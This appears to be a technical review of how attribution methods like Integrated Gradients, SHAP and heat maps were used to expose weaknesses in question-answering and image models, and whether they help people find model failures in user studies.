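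Bacha and George found the square by looking at the training data. They compared how the test photograph and each training picture would change the network's weights, and treated the training pictures with the most similar effect as the most influential. These pictures showed sheep with red squares, and a heat map of the pixels that made them influential highlighted the square. In another experiment, they varied the share of dog pictures in the training data that had a coloured square. As that share rose, the network relied more on the square, and more of the highlighted pixels fell inside it. This approach requires access to the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely publish.

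### From an attribution to a test

An attribution may look strange because the model is using the wrong part of the input or because the attribution method is misrepresenting the model. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that reliably distinguished these causes, so they turned to mathematical properties that an attribution method should satisfy. These properties rule out some faults in the method, but, as the theorem shows, they don't guarantee that an attribution predicts the model's behaviour.

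An attribution therefore justifies a hypothesis, which the investigator has to test by changing the input. If an irrelevant word has a high score, replacing it should change the answer. If an essential word has a low score, as "symmetrical" did in the question about the bricks, the model may keep its answer even when replacing the word makes that answer wrong. The replacements should read naturally, because a model that has never seen a sentence with a missing word may respond oddly to one. Investigators should also make similar changes to words with average scores, since a model that changes its answer after almost any edit would seem to confirm every hypothesis.

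If the attribution and the test conflict, as they did over "documentary", the test is better evidence of what the model does with such inputs. Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to choose which words to change, then tested the model by counting how often it gave a wrong answer.

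## How did attributions expose weaknesses in three question-answering models?

Mudrakarta and colleagues studied one model for images, one for tables and one for passages, all released between 2016 and 2018. They did not retrain any of them. For each model they followed the same four steps:

1. Use Integrated Gradients to score how much each word of a question contributed to the model's answer. The reference input is an empty question with the same image, table or passage.
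2. Look for surprising scores, such as a low one for an important noun or a high one for "in" or "the".
3. Write changed questions that should expose the fault if the scores are right.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on them.

The second step relies on human judgement, but almost anyone can tell which words in a question matter. The scores are also quick to compute, taking less than half a second per example according to a talk by Mudrakarta and colleagues about the study.

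### Images

The image model, by Kazemi and Elqursh, chooses among the 3,000 most common answers in its training data. It scored 61.1% on VQA's validation questions, compared with 66.7% for the best model at the time. Attributions were often high for words such as "what", "how", "there" and "doing", and often low for nouns.

To see how few words the model needed, Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often they had the highest attribution in a question. They then deleted all but the top-ranked words from every question, varying how many they kept. The top six were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". When they kept only "color", the model retained more than half of its original accuracy.

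This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because most questions don't contain "color" and so became empty, and the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy (about 27% of the questions right) even when every question was empty. A question such as "What color is the cone?" became just "color", which still indicates what kind of answer to give. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude from the empty questions that the model relies largely on the image, but it could also have scored this well by giving a common answer such as "yes" whatever the image, and they did not test it without images. They also did not try other lists of words. Most of the top six words are very common in questions, so a list ordered by frequency might have worked about as well.

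They then replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently had a low attribution, so "What is the man doing?" became "What is the tweet doing?" On average across ten such nouns, including "childhood" and "copyrights", the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. This suggests severe overstability, although it's unclear how a good model should answer a question about something that isn't in the image. One example from the talk is easier to interpret. The model answered "very" both when asked how symmetrical the white bricks were and when asked how asymmetrical they were.

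The most informative experiment added a phrase to the start of every question. Three phrases used words with high attributions, and three control phrases used words with low attributions.

| Phrase | Attributions of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "in not a lot of words" | High | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Low | 51.3% |
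| "answer this" | Low | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Low | 49.8% |

None of the phrases changes the question's meaning, so the drops show oversensitivity. This probably has the same cause as the overstability. If a few generic words largely determine the answer, replacing a noun will often leave it unchanged, while adding more generic words can change it completely.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also report combined scores of 19% for the first three phrases and 46.9% for the controls. A combined score counts a question as right only if the model answers it correctly with all three phrases, so it can't be higher than the lowest single score. If the first three phrases had caused errors independently, the combined score would have been about 10% (0.611 × 0.58 × 0.53 × 0.52). If they had all caused errors on the same questions, it would have been 31.7%. The actual score of 19% is between the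 two, so the phrases partly affected different questions.

The combined score shows how few answers stay correct whichever of the three phrases is added. But someone using the model would add one phrase at most, so the scores for single phrases are a better guide to the practical effect. On average, the phrases with high attributions lowered accuracy by 28 points and the controls lowered it by 9.

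The controls are shorter on average, which might explain some of the difference. But "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and the model scored 17 points lower with the first. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote all the phrases by hand and don't report how many others they tried, but a gap this large is good evidence that the attributions helped them choose effective words.

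### Tables

The table model, Neural Programmer, turns a question into a program of four operations, each applied to a column of the table. To name the person with the lowest score, for example, it can run "reset" twice, then "min" on the score column and "print" on the name column. It scored 33.5% on the validation questions of WikiTableQuestions, the best result at the time for a system trained only on final answers rather than correct programs.

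Because the program is visible, Mudrakarta and colleagues could attribute each choice of operation to the words of the question. For "Which nation earned the most gold medals?", Neural Programmer chose "first", which takes the top row of the table. The answer was right only because the table listed the nations in order of rank. Among the words, "gold" had the highest attribution for this choice (0.98), and "most" had a negative one (−0.62). With an empty question, the model would have chosen "max", which suits the actual question better. An extra input that measures how well each column matches the question had the largest attribution (1.96), so a list of word scores would have left it out.

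The researchers then listed the words that most often triggered each operation. Many made sense, such as "least" for "min". But "not" was a trigger for "min", "next" and "last", and "the" was a trigger for "min" and "last". They used such words to write phrases that don't change a question's meaning, and tried each phrase at the start and at the end of questions. The two control phrases used words with low attributions.

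| Added phrase | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| "in not many words" | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| "if its all the same" | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| "one way or another" | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| "please answer" (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| "do you know" (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

The combined score was 3.3% for the four trigger phrases and 27.1% for the two controls. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the trigger phrases, because the model had to answer a question correctly with all four of them but with only two controls. Two of the trigger phrases, "In not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", had a combined score of 5.6%, which is a fairer comparison and still far below 27.1%.

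Small, natural changes in wording could also alter the program. Asked which country won the most medals, Neural Programmer looked for the largest total and answered "Cuba". Asked which country won "the most number of medals", it looked for the most bronze medals and answered "Argentina". Deleting common words such as "the", "at" and "is" lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%, and the image model's from 61.1% to 52.0%. People often leave out such words when they search, typing "top ethnicity" instead of "what ethnicity is at the top?", so this weakness could affect ordinary users.

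Like the image model, Neural Programmer kept more than half of its original accuracy with only five words: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker that the software adds when part of the question matches the table. It also still had its scores for how well each column matched the question, so the five words were not its only information.

The researchers also gave Neural Programmer each table with an empty question, and called the result the table's default program. Two programs were the default for 177 of the 320 tables the researchers list. One of these, common for medal tables, leaves out the last row and then finds a maximum. This is sensible if the last row contains totals, but some medal tables have no such row. Attributions to the column names suggested that names such as "gold", "silver" and "bronze" triggered this program, although these names don't show whether a table has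 a row of totals.

With real questions, 36.9% of the operations matched the table's default. Mudrakarta and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies heavily on the table. But some of the overlap may be harmless, because all the default programs start with "reset" and nearly all end with "print", and many correct programs do too.

Finally, they tested Neural Programmer on altered versions of the tables that Pasupat and Liang had made for an earlier study. Its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%, so nearly a third of its apparent success depended on features of the original tables, such as the order of the rows. Measuring this drop didn't require attributions, but they helped explain it by showing that the model chose "first" for a question about the most medals. Training on altered tables may help, since another model for the same dataset, trained on correct programs, gained 7% in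 accuracy from using such tables.

### Passages

Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to explain why some of Jia and Liang's distracting sentences misled a model that answers questions about passages, and others did not. The model, by Yu and colleagues, had an F1 score of 84.6 on SQuAD, the best at the time.

The analysis began with 100 examples. One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and "Australia" had a high attribution. A distracting sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not mislead the model, but a version that kept "Australia" did. Another question asked whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV, and "Super" had a low attribution. A distracting sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer. This suggested that a distracting sentence is more likely to work if it keeps the words the model relies on and changes only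 the ones it ignores.

The test used 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly before a distracting sentence was added. The sentence misled the model on 508 of them. It failed to mislead the model on 63% of the questions where a noun or adjective with a high attribution was missing from the sentence, and on 40% of the others. These percentages imply that the two groups contained about 400 and 600 questions, since 0.63 × 400 + 0.40 × 600 = 492, the number of questions on which the sentence failed to mislead the model.

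The paper's introduction describes the sentences as "50% more likely" to succeed when they include the question's top-attributed nouns. In the detailed results, the two groups' success rates were 60% and 37%, a relative difference of about 62%. The 50% and 62% figures may differ because the introduction mentions only nouns, while the groups also take account of adjectives.

A difference of 23 percentage points between groups this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not make individual cases easy to predict. Predicting failure for the first group and success for the second would have been right about 61% of the time, compared with 51% for always predicting success. Ye and colleagues later got almost the same result, 61.6%, for Integrated Gradients on a similar task.

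It is also uncertain how much of the difference comes from attributions. A sentence that keeps an important noun is more similar to the question, and Jia and Liang had already found that matching words mislead models. Keeping any noun might have worked nearly as well, which the researchers could have tested by also grouping the questions by whether the sentence kept a noun with a low attribution. The rewritten sentences have the same problem. In three of the five examples in the paper, the researchers restored an important word but also moved the sentence to the start of the passage, so either change could have misled the model.

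### Would simpler tests have found the same faults?

Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that attributions helped them find weaknesses "more effectively than conventional methods", meaning methods based on validation sets. Their experiments show faults that validation accuracy had missed. But they did not measure how long people took using either approach, or compare how many faults two groups of investigators found with the same resources.

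Simpler tests had already exposed some of the faults. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) found that three VQA models kept between 67% and 74% of their accuracy when given only the first half of each question. One of them scored 54% with the full question and 24% from the image alone, so it kept about 44% of its accuracy without the question, the same share as the model in the 2018 study.

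Agrawal and colleagues also deleted one part of speech at a time. Removing question words such as "what" and "how" changed the most answers, and removing pronouns changed the fewest, which suggests the same reliance on generic words. They then looked at questions that appeared with at least 25 images. For 56% of these questions, one model gave the same answer for at least half of the images.

According to Mudrakarta and colleagues, their word-dropping test explains these results, because many of the words with high attributions come at the start of a question. The test also identified "color", which often comes in the middle and which a test of opening words could miss. This is an advantage over cutting questions short, but less of an advantage over deleting words individually. Deleting each word of a ten-word question in turn takes ten extra runs of the model, usually fewer than the gradient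 calculations that Integrated Gradients needs. Deletion can miss a word if another word has the same effect, but it needs little computation for short questions, and the study did not try it.

The attributions also left out some of the worst cases. For the image model, Mudrakarta and colleagues excluded every question that got the same answer as an empty question, because attribution scores are uninformative in those cases. These are the clearest examples of a model ignoring the question. A partial-input test reveals them immediately, but an investigator who looked only at attributions would never see them.

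The study therefore supports only the conclusion that attributions suggested specific words to test, and that phrases built from those words hurt the models' performance far more than the controls did. It did not establish whether another way of choosing words would have revealed as much, or revealed it sooner.

### Questions from blind users

*Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020) describes a similar experiment on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs that blind people took when they wanted help with a question. The questions are often conversational, so a real user might say something like "answer this for me." Many of the photographs don't show what the person asked about, so "unanswerable" is often the right answer.

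Halbe computed attributions for a model trained on VQA v2, because VizWiz was too small to give reliable scores for generic words. The words with high scores again included "what", "many", "is" and "how". Halbe then tried phrases on two other models trained on VizWiz. One was Pythia, which won the 2018 VizWiz challenge, and the other had the same design as Kazemi and Elqursh's model.

| Question | Pythia | Kazemi and Elqursh's design |
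|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53% | 48.8% |
| With "answer this for me" at the start | 46.27% | 45.90% |
| With "what is the answer to" at the start | 43.46% | 44.72% |
| With "in not many words" at the start | 42.29% | 44.50% |
| With the most damaging combination of phrases | 38.16% | 38.44% |
| Empty | 35.43% | 38.35% |

With the most damaging combinations, both models scored close to what they did on empty questions. Pythia called 97% of the questions unanswerable when they began with "in not many words what is the answer to", up from 58% without the phrase. Calling a question unanswerable is safer for a blind user than giving a confident wrong answer, but a model that does it this often is nearly useless.

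The result shows that phrases chosen with one model's attributions can disrupt other models. It is weaker evidence that the attributions were needed to choose them, because Halbe did not include control phrases. In 2018, "answer this for me" was a control, and the image model's accuracy was 17 points higher with it than with "in not many words". Halbe used it as an attack, and the two phrases' effects differed by only 4 points for Pythia and 1.4 for the other model. Almost any unfamiliar addition may have made these models more likely to answer "unanswerable".

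Pythia did not have the earlier image model's overstability. When Halbe replaced words in a question with low-attribution words that changed its meaning, Pythia usually answered "unanswerable". It also gave that answer to more than 90% of absurd questions, such as which country's flag was in a photograph with no flag. These responses are correct, but less impressive from a model that already called 58% of ordinary questions unanswerable.

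### Do the findings hold for later models?

Later research on text models casts doubt on one step of the workflow, inferring that a model ignores an important word because the word has a low attribution. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, trained five BERT-family models on questions such as "Which film came out earlier?" They then changed "earlier" to "later" and compared the results with the attributions of the comparison word.

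| Model | F1, original question | F1, changed question | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 33.8% | 67.0% |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 86.3% | 16.3% |

The last two columns show how often each method scored the comparison word significantly above irrelevant words, counting only cases where the model answered both versions of the question correctly. Integrated Gradients made the weakest model appear to use the comparison word most consistently. An investigator following the 2018 workflow would have suspected that RoBERTa-large ignored "earlier", but the changed questions would then have shown that it almost never ignored the word.

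Ray Choudhury and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that Integrated Gradients may not reflect how these models work, and occlusion may be better. The other is that BERT-small may have relied too much on a few common words. It answered 87% of the original questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older" exactly right, but only 28% of the others. In either case, the size of the attribution for the right word did not indicate whether a model was good or bad. Their settings also differed from those of the 2018 study, including the reference input, and changing that input can change attribution scores considerably.

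More recent studies have run similar tests on vision-language models without using attributions. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) changed the subject of the image instead of the subject of the question. They had Gemini 3 replace an object in a photograph, such as a baseball glove, with something unrelated, then asked models whether the original object was there. The right answer is "no", whereas a question about an imaginary tweet has no right answer. Six open models answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. LLaVA-1.5-7B did worst, and Qwen3-VL-32B (35%) did no better than the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B (27%).

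The surroundings probably explain many of these answers, since a baseball field makes a glove likely. When Lan and colleagues blacked out only the object's pixels, the same six models still answered "yes" to between 75% and 94% of the questions. But a glove-shaped black patch is itself a clue, so replacing the object is the better test. A few of the "yes" answers may also have been right if the edit left a second glove in the picture.

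Harmless additions to a question seem to lower accuracy less than they did in 2018. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, had AI models add unnecessary details to 1,000 VQA v2 questions, such as where a person was standing. They kept the questions that people still answered the same way. On yes/no and number questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually fell, by 13% at most. A single phrase had cut the 2018 image model's accuracy by almost half. The comparison is rough, because Shah and colleagues did not choose their additions to exploit known weaknesses. Phrases based on these models' attributions might lower accuracy more.

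### Shortcuts in medical images

Attributions have had some of their clearest successes with image models, where a heat map can show a shortcut. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* describes a 2025 study in which researchers at the Berlin institute examined foundation models, large models that other developers adapt for their own purposes. These models had learned without labels, so there was no answer to attribute. The researchers instead asked why a model treated two images as similar. They used BiLRP, a form of relevance propagation that scores pairs of features, one from each image.

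PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, correctly rated two lung X-rays as similar. BiLRP attributions showed that this rating depended largely on text written on both images and much less on the lungs. The fault came from CLIP, the general image model on which PubMedCLIP was built. According to BIFOLD, common benchmarks do not detect it. It could affect every model built on CLIP, so it is more serious than a shortcut in one finished system.

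The same researchers found that popular methods for detecting defects in manufactured goods relied on fine-grained image detail irrelevant to the task. A less noisy image could therefore make a detector miss real defects. Developers would struggle to predict this fault because they would normally expect better images to help.

A study of brain scans shows in more detail how heat maps and changed inputs can work together. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) used 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 people without it, keeping each person's scans in the same part of the data. They trained the same kind of network on eight versions of the scans. For some versions, they used software to remove the skull, a common preparation step. For others, they reduced every point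 to black or white, which removes the texture of the brain tissue but keeps its shape.

| Scans | With texture | Without texture |
|---|---|---|
| Skull left in | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Skull removed | 81.6% | 81.6% |

The figures without texture are for the strictest of three black-and-white thresholds. With the skull removed, losing the texture made no difference to accuracy. Relevance propagation showed that these networks relied mainly on the outline of the brain, which is much sharper once the skull is removed.

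The accuracy figures alone would not have established this. A network trained on scans without texture has to use shape, but one trained on full scans might still use texture, just as a model can use an image it doesn't need. The heat maps provide some of the missing evidence. With the skull removed, the maps for scans with and without texture were fairly similar, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.58. Tinauer and colleagues also compared the same reference map with maps for scans that still had the skull, and found correlations of only 0.08 to 0.23.

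A heat map can't show whether the outline is a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so some of the information in its outline may be a real sign of the disease. But if the network depends on how a program removed the skull from the scans, its accuracy could fall at a hospital that uses different software. Preparing the same scans with another program and running the trained network on them would test this directly.

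## Do people find failures faster with attributions?

The researchers who used heat maps to find the shortcuts in medical images were already looking for such faults. Most developers, by contrast, have a model that scores well, no particular fault in mind, and limited time to search. Several experiments have tested whether attributions help people in roughly this position.

### What a fair test needs

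A fair test starts with a model that has a known fault, so that researchers can tell whether a participant found it. One group sees examples with the model's predictions and attributions, while a control group sees the same material without the attributions. Both groups get equal time. The researchers then measure a definite outcome, such as the number of failures found, the time taken to find one, or the share of correct verdicts on whether a model is sound. CheckList's user study came close to this design, with equal time and a count of serious bugs, but it tested a list of abilities instead of attributions.

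The choice of examples also matters, as Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*. They deleted every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews and trained BERT on the rest. On test reviews that contained the word, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, about chance. Integrated Gradients made the fault easy to notice in some of these reviews, but fewer than 3.3% of all the reviews contained the word. Someone who looked at 15 random reviews would have at most a 40% chance (1 − 0.967¹⁵) of seeing even one review with the word, and would probably need to see several to notice a pattern.

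Many experiments show participants only examples that the fault affects, so participants don't have to search for them. Idahl and colleagues wrote in 2021 that earlier evaluations had mostly ignored how fast people find a bug.

### Dogs on planted backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. For each model, participants saw photographs of four dog breeds with the model's predictions and heat maps, then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

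One model had learned a shortcut because each dog breed in its training photographs had its own background, such as a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test photographs had the same backgrounds. The table gives the median ratings for this model and a normal one. SmoothGrad, one of the three methods, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
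|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Attributions can reveal this kind of shortcut. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a network on birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. Maps from all 15 methods tested closely resembled a map that marked only the background, with similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98 out of 1. In the user study, most participants said that the faulty model's heat maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected models that got the breeds wrong much more firmly, and they usually cited the wrong predictions rather than the heat maps as their reason.

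Integrated Gradients did not help participants tell the two models apart. On average, they rated the normal model 2.8 and the faulty one 3.05. With the other two methods, the faulty model scored 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the normal one. But we can't tell how much the heat maps helped, because every participant saw them and there was no control group. Dogs pasted onto odd backgrounds may have looked suspicious enough by themselves.

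### Testers with and without a warning

In a larger study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the missing control group. They gave a similar task to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned a randomly chosen group that a model might rely on an irrelevant signal and told the others nothing.

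Some participants saw only predictions, and others saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV or influence functions. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, such as floppy ears. Influence functions identify the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
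|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for people who weren't warned, and that only TCAV worked for people who were. They were looking for a clear rejection, and a median of 3 means that participants were undecided and had not found the fault. By a milder standard, SmoothGrad helped a little. People who saw its maps rated the faulty model a point below the normal one, whereas people who saw only predictions rated it the same or higher. But among people who were warned, SmoothGrad's effect on ratings of the faulty model was not statistically significant. Influence functions seem to have made people warier of both models without helping them tell the two apart.

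### Can a program see what people miss?

Heat maps might fail in such tests because they contain too little information, or because people can't read the information they contain. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these possibilities by replacing the human judge with a classifier:

1. Train 100 image models on pictures with a planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise), and another 100 on clean pictures.
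2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from one explanation whether the model behind it relies on the signal.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each kind. Its accuracy is the score, and guessing gives 50%.

With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes, depending on the signal, and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second set, it was just as accurate with clean pictures of shapes that had no link to the signal. A person would see nothing unusual in those heat maps.

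The maps clearly contained information about the fault. Cardozo and colleagues describe the signal as unknown, but they trained their classifier on explanations from 70 models with the same fault. A developer who had 70 such models would already know what was wrong. The experiment does not show whether a classifier trained on some faults could detect a different one.

### Huskies, wolves and foxes

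The best evidence for attributions comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). The study tested 1,150 crowdworkers to see whether heat maps helped them learn to predict an image model's answers. One model was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Another classified leaves from two plant families that non-experts struggle to tell apart. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

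In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Most groups saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so a map could help only by teaching something about the model. One control group saw no maps. Another saw maps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the model, in case any map made people pay more attention. For huskies and wolves, the model got half the pictures shown wrong, so people could not do well just by recognising the animals.

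The table gives average accuracy over the three tests. The results come from 723 people who passed the researchers' checks, about 30 in each group.

| Shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
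| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. With attributions, people also learned from fewer examples. After five pictures of huskies and wolves, the Grad-CAM group predicted 77.6% of the model's answers correctly, while the group without maps predicted 62.9% after 15. The researchers did not compare how long each group took.

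Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed for foxes because a heat map shows where the important evidence is but not what it is. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. Across the three tasks, maps tended to help less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. The usual automatic measures of a method's quality, which are based on how far a model's score falls when the highlighted pixels are removed, did not predict which methods would help people. Fel, one of the researchers, likewise concludes in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) that attributions can identify biases in simple settings but are ineffective in complex ones.

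The husky result is strong evidence that people can learn about a shortcut from a heat map. It is weaker evidence about debugging, because participants predicted answers and did not have to report a fault. Also, half of the pictures they saw were failures, while a developer testing a model with 95% accuracy would see about one failure in every 20 random pictures.

### A fault spread across many records

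Some faults in training data leave no obvious sign in any single example. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, studied a common one, filling in missing values with an average. In records of adults' incomes, they replaced the ages of 10% of those earning more than $50,000 with the average age, 38. Eighty crowdworkers then judged whether different models had been trained on data with this fault. Each practised on 15 cases with feedback, then judged another 15 without it.

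The researchers also trained a simulated user, a machine-learning model that receives the same information as a participant, to screen explanation methods cheaply before testing them on people. For each case, the participants and the simulated user received information on 1,000 records, which the participants saw as scatter plots. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it shows each feature's contribution directly.

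| Information given | People's accuracy | Simulated user's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 67.4% | 100% |
| GAM | 64.4% | 100% |
| LIME | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% | 67.3% |

SHAP and the GAM helped people significantly more than LIME or predictions alone. The 27-point gap between SHAP and predictions alone probably overstates the benefit, because people who saw only predictions did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. People who used SHAP did about 17 points better than chance.

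Combining many records was essential, at least for the simulated user. Its accuracy was 63.2% with SHAP values for only one record, 84% with ten and 99.8% with 100. A person who looked at explanations one at a time would probably have missed the fault.

A second experiment with 80 crowdworkers reversed the ranking of the methods. Chen and colleagues asked them whether increasing a certain feature would raise a model's output. People with LIME were right 69.4% of the time, those without an explanation 48.6%, and those with SHAP 41.4%. SHAP's failure is unsurprising, since the impossibility theorem shows that attributions of its kind cannot reliably answer this question. Developers therefore need some idea of what the fault might be to choose a useful method.

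### Predicting the mistakes of question-answering models

For visual question answering, the most direct test showed no benefit from attributions. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues gave each of 280 crowdworkers one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different images. Some predicted whether a model from 2016 would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The first 50 images were for practice.

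Workers who got feedback during practice correctly predicted whether the model would succeed or fail about 76% of the time, compared with 63% without feedback. They predicted its exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21%. They noticed, for example, that the model was bad at detailed counting. Some workers saw Grad-CAM maps, the model's own attention maps or its confidence in its top five answers. None of these made a statistically significant difference, whether or not the workers also got feedback.

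As with the planted signals, the maps contained information that people did not use. A small neural network predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy from the question and a Grad-CAM map, compared with 65% from the question and ordinary image features. However, the network had trained on far more examples than any worker saw. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see false patterns in the explanations.

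*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion. Its participants also predicted whether a model would be right, and explanations improved their predictions when it was wrong. This improvement is only useful if people do not also start to distrust correct answers, since a person who always predicted failure would catch every mistake.

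González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, tested quotations from a source, rather than attributions, as explanations and timed the participants. Their 525 crowdworkers accepted or rejected answers from a system that searches Wikipedia, and half of the answers were wrong. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 15 cents. Some workers heard only the answer, and 57.2% of their verdicts were correct. Others also got the system's confidence, and some of those also got a sentence or a paragraph from the article.

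| Given with the answer | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers rejected | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, spoken | 68.1% | 60% | 9.4 |
| Confidence and a sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 66% | 24.3 |
| Confidence and a sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 68% | 10.4 |
| Confidence and a paragraph, on screen | 77.6% | 70% | 16.1 |

The passages made people more accurate but little or no faster at rejecting wrong answers. At these speeds, people would reject about 1.9 wrong answers a minute when they heard only the system's confidence, 2.0 with a sentence on screen, 1.3 with a paragraph on screen and 0.8 with a spoken sentence. No group saw the confidence alone on screen, so some of the difference may come from reading instead of listening. The researchers had also removed questions where the system gave the right answer but cited an irrelevant passage, which made the passages more trustworthy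 than they would be in practice.

### Which experiments measured speed?

None of these experiments with attributions compared how long people took with and without them.

| Experiment | Explanations | Control group without explanations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Grad-CAM, attention maps, confidence | Yes | Average length of each task, but not by group |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Heat maps | No | Not measured |
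| González and colleagues | Passages from Wikipedia | Yes | Measured for each group |
| Colin and colleagues | Heat maps | Yes | Not measured, but tested after 5, 10 and 15 pictures |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Heat maps, TCAV, influence functions | Yes | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | SHAP, GAM, LIME | Yes | Not measured |

These results therefore do not establish that attributions help people find failures faster. The husky experiment comes closest, because participants with heat maps needed fewer examples. They might still have needed more time, since a picture with a heat map takes longer to study than a picture alone.

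### Visible faults and suspected faults

Much of the variation in these results depends on whether the fault is visible in the input and whether the person already suspects it. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested the first condition by training models to rely on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the planted signal. For dog photographs with a tag, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, but with a blurred background it was only 0.29 to 0.35. A blur covers a large area and has no outline, so a heat map has nothing distinct to mark.

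Suspecting a flaw helps people decide which examples to look at and how to read them. A developer who suspects that a model relies on hospital tags can choose X-rays that have one. Otherwise, they may look only at X-rays without tags, where the map cannot highlight the cause. The husky experiment is a partial exception because nobody told participants about the snow. But the background filled much of each picture, and the many wrong answers gave people a reason to look for an explanation. Even a warning isn't always enough, as the undecided testers with SmoothGrad maps showed.

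González and colleagues suggest another reason some explanations help more than others. People may learn something new from a Wikipedia passage, while highlighting in a film review only marks words they can already read. By this reasoning, a heat map should help most when it highlights a region the viewer would not have expected to matter, such as the snow behind a husky.

Heat maps can cause a false alarm even when the signal is visible and suspected. On dog photographs with a tag, the heat maps of normal models that did not rely on the tag still had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the map that marked only the tag. A developer who saw one of these heat maps could easily reject a sound model.

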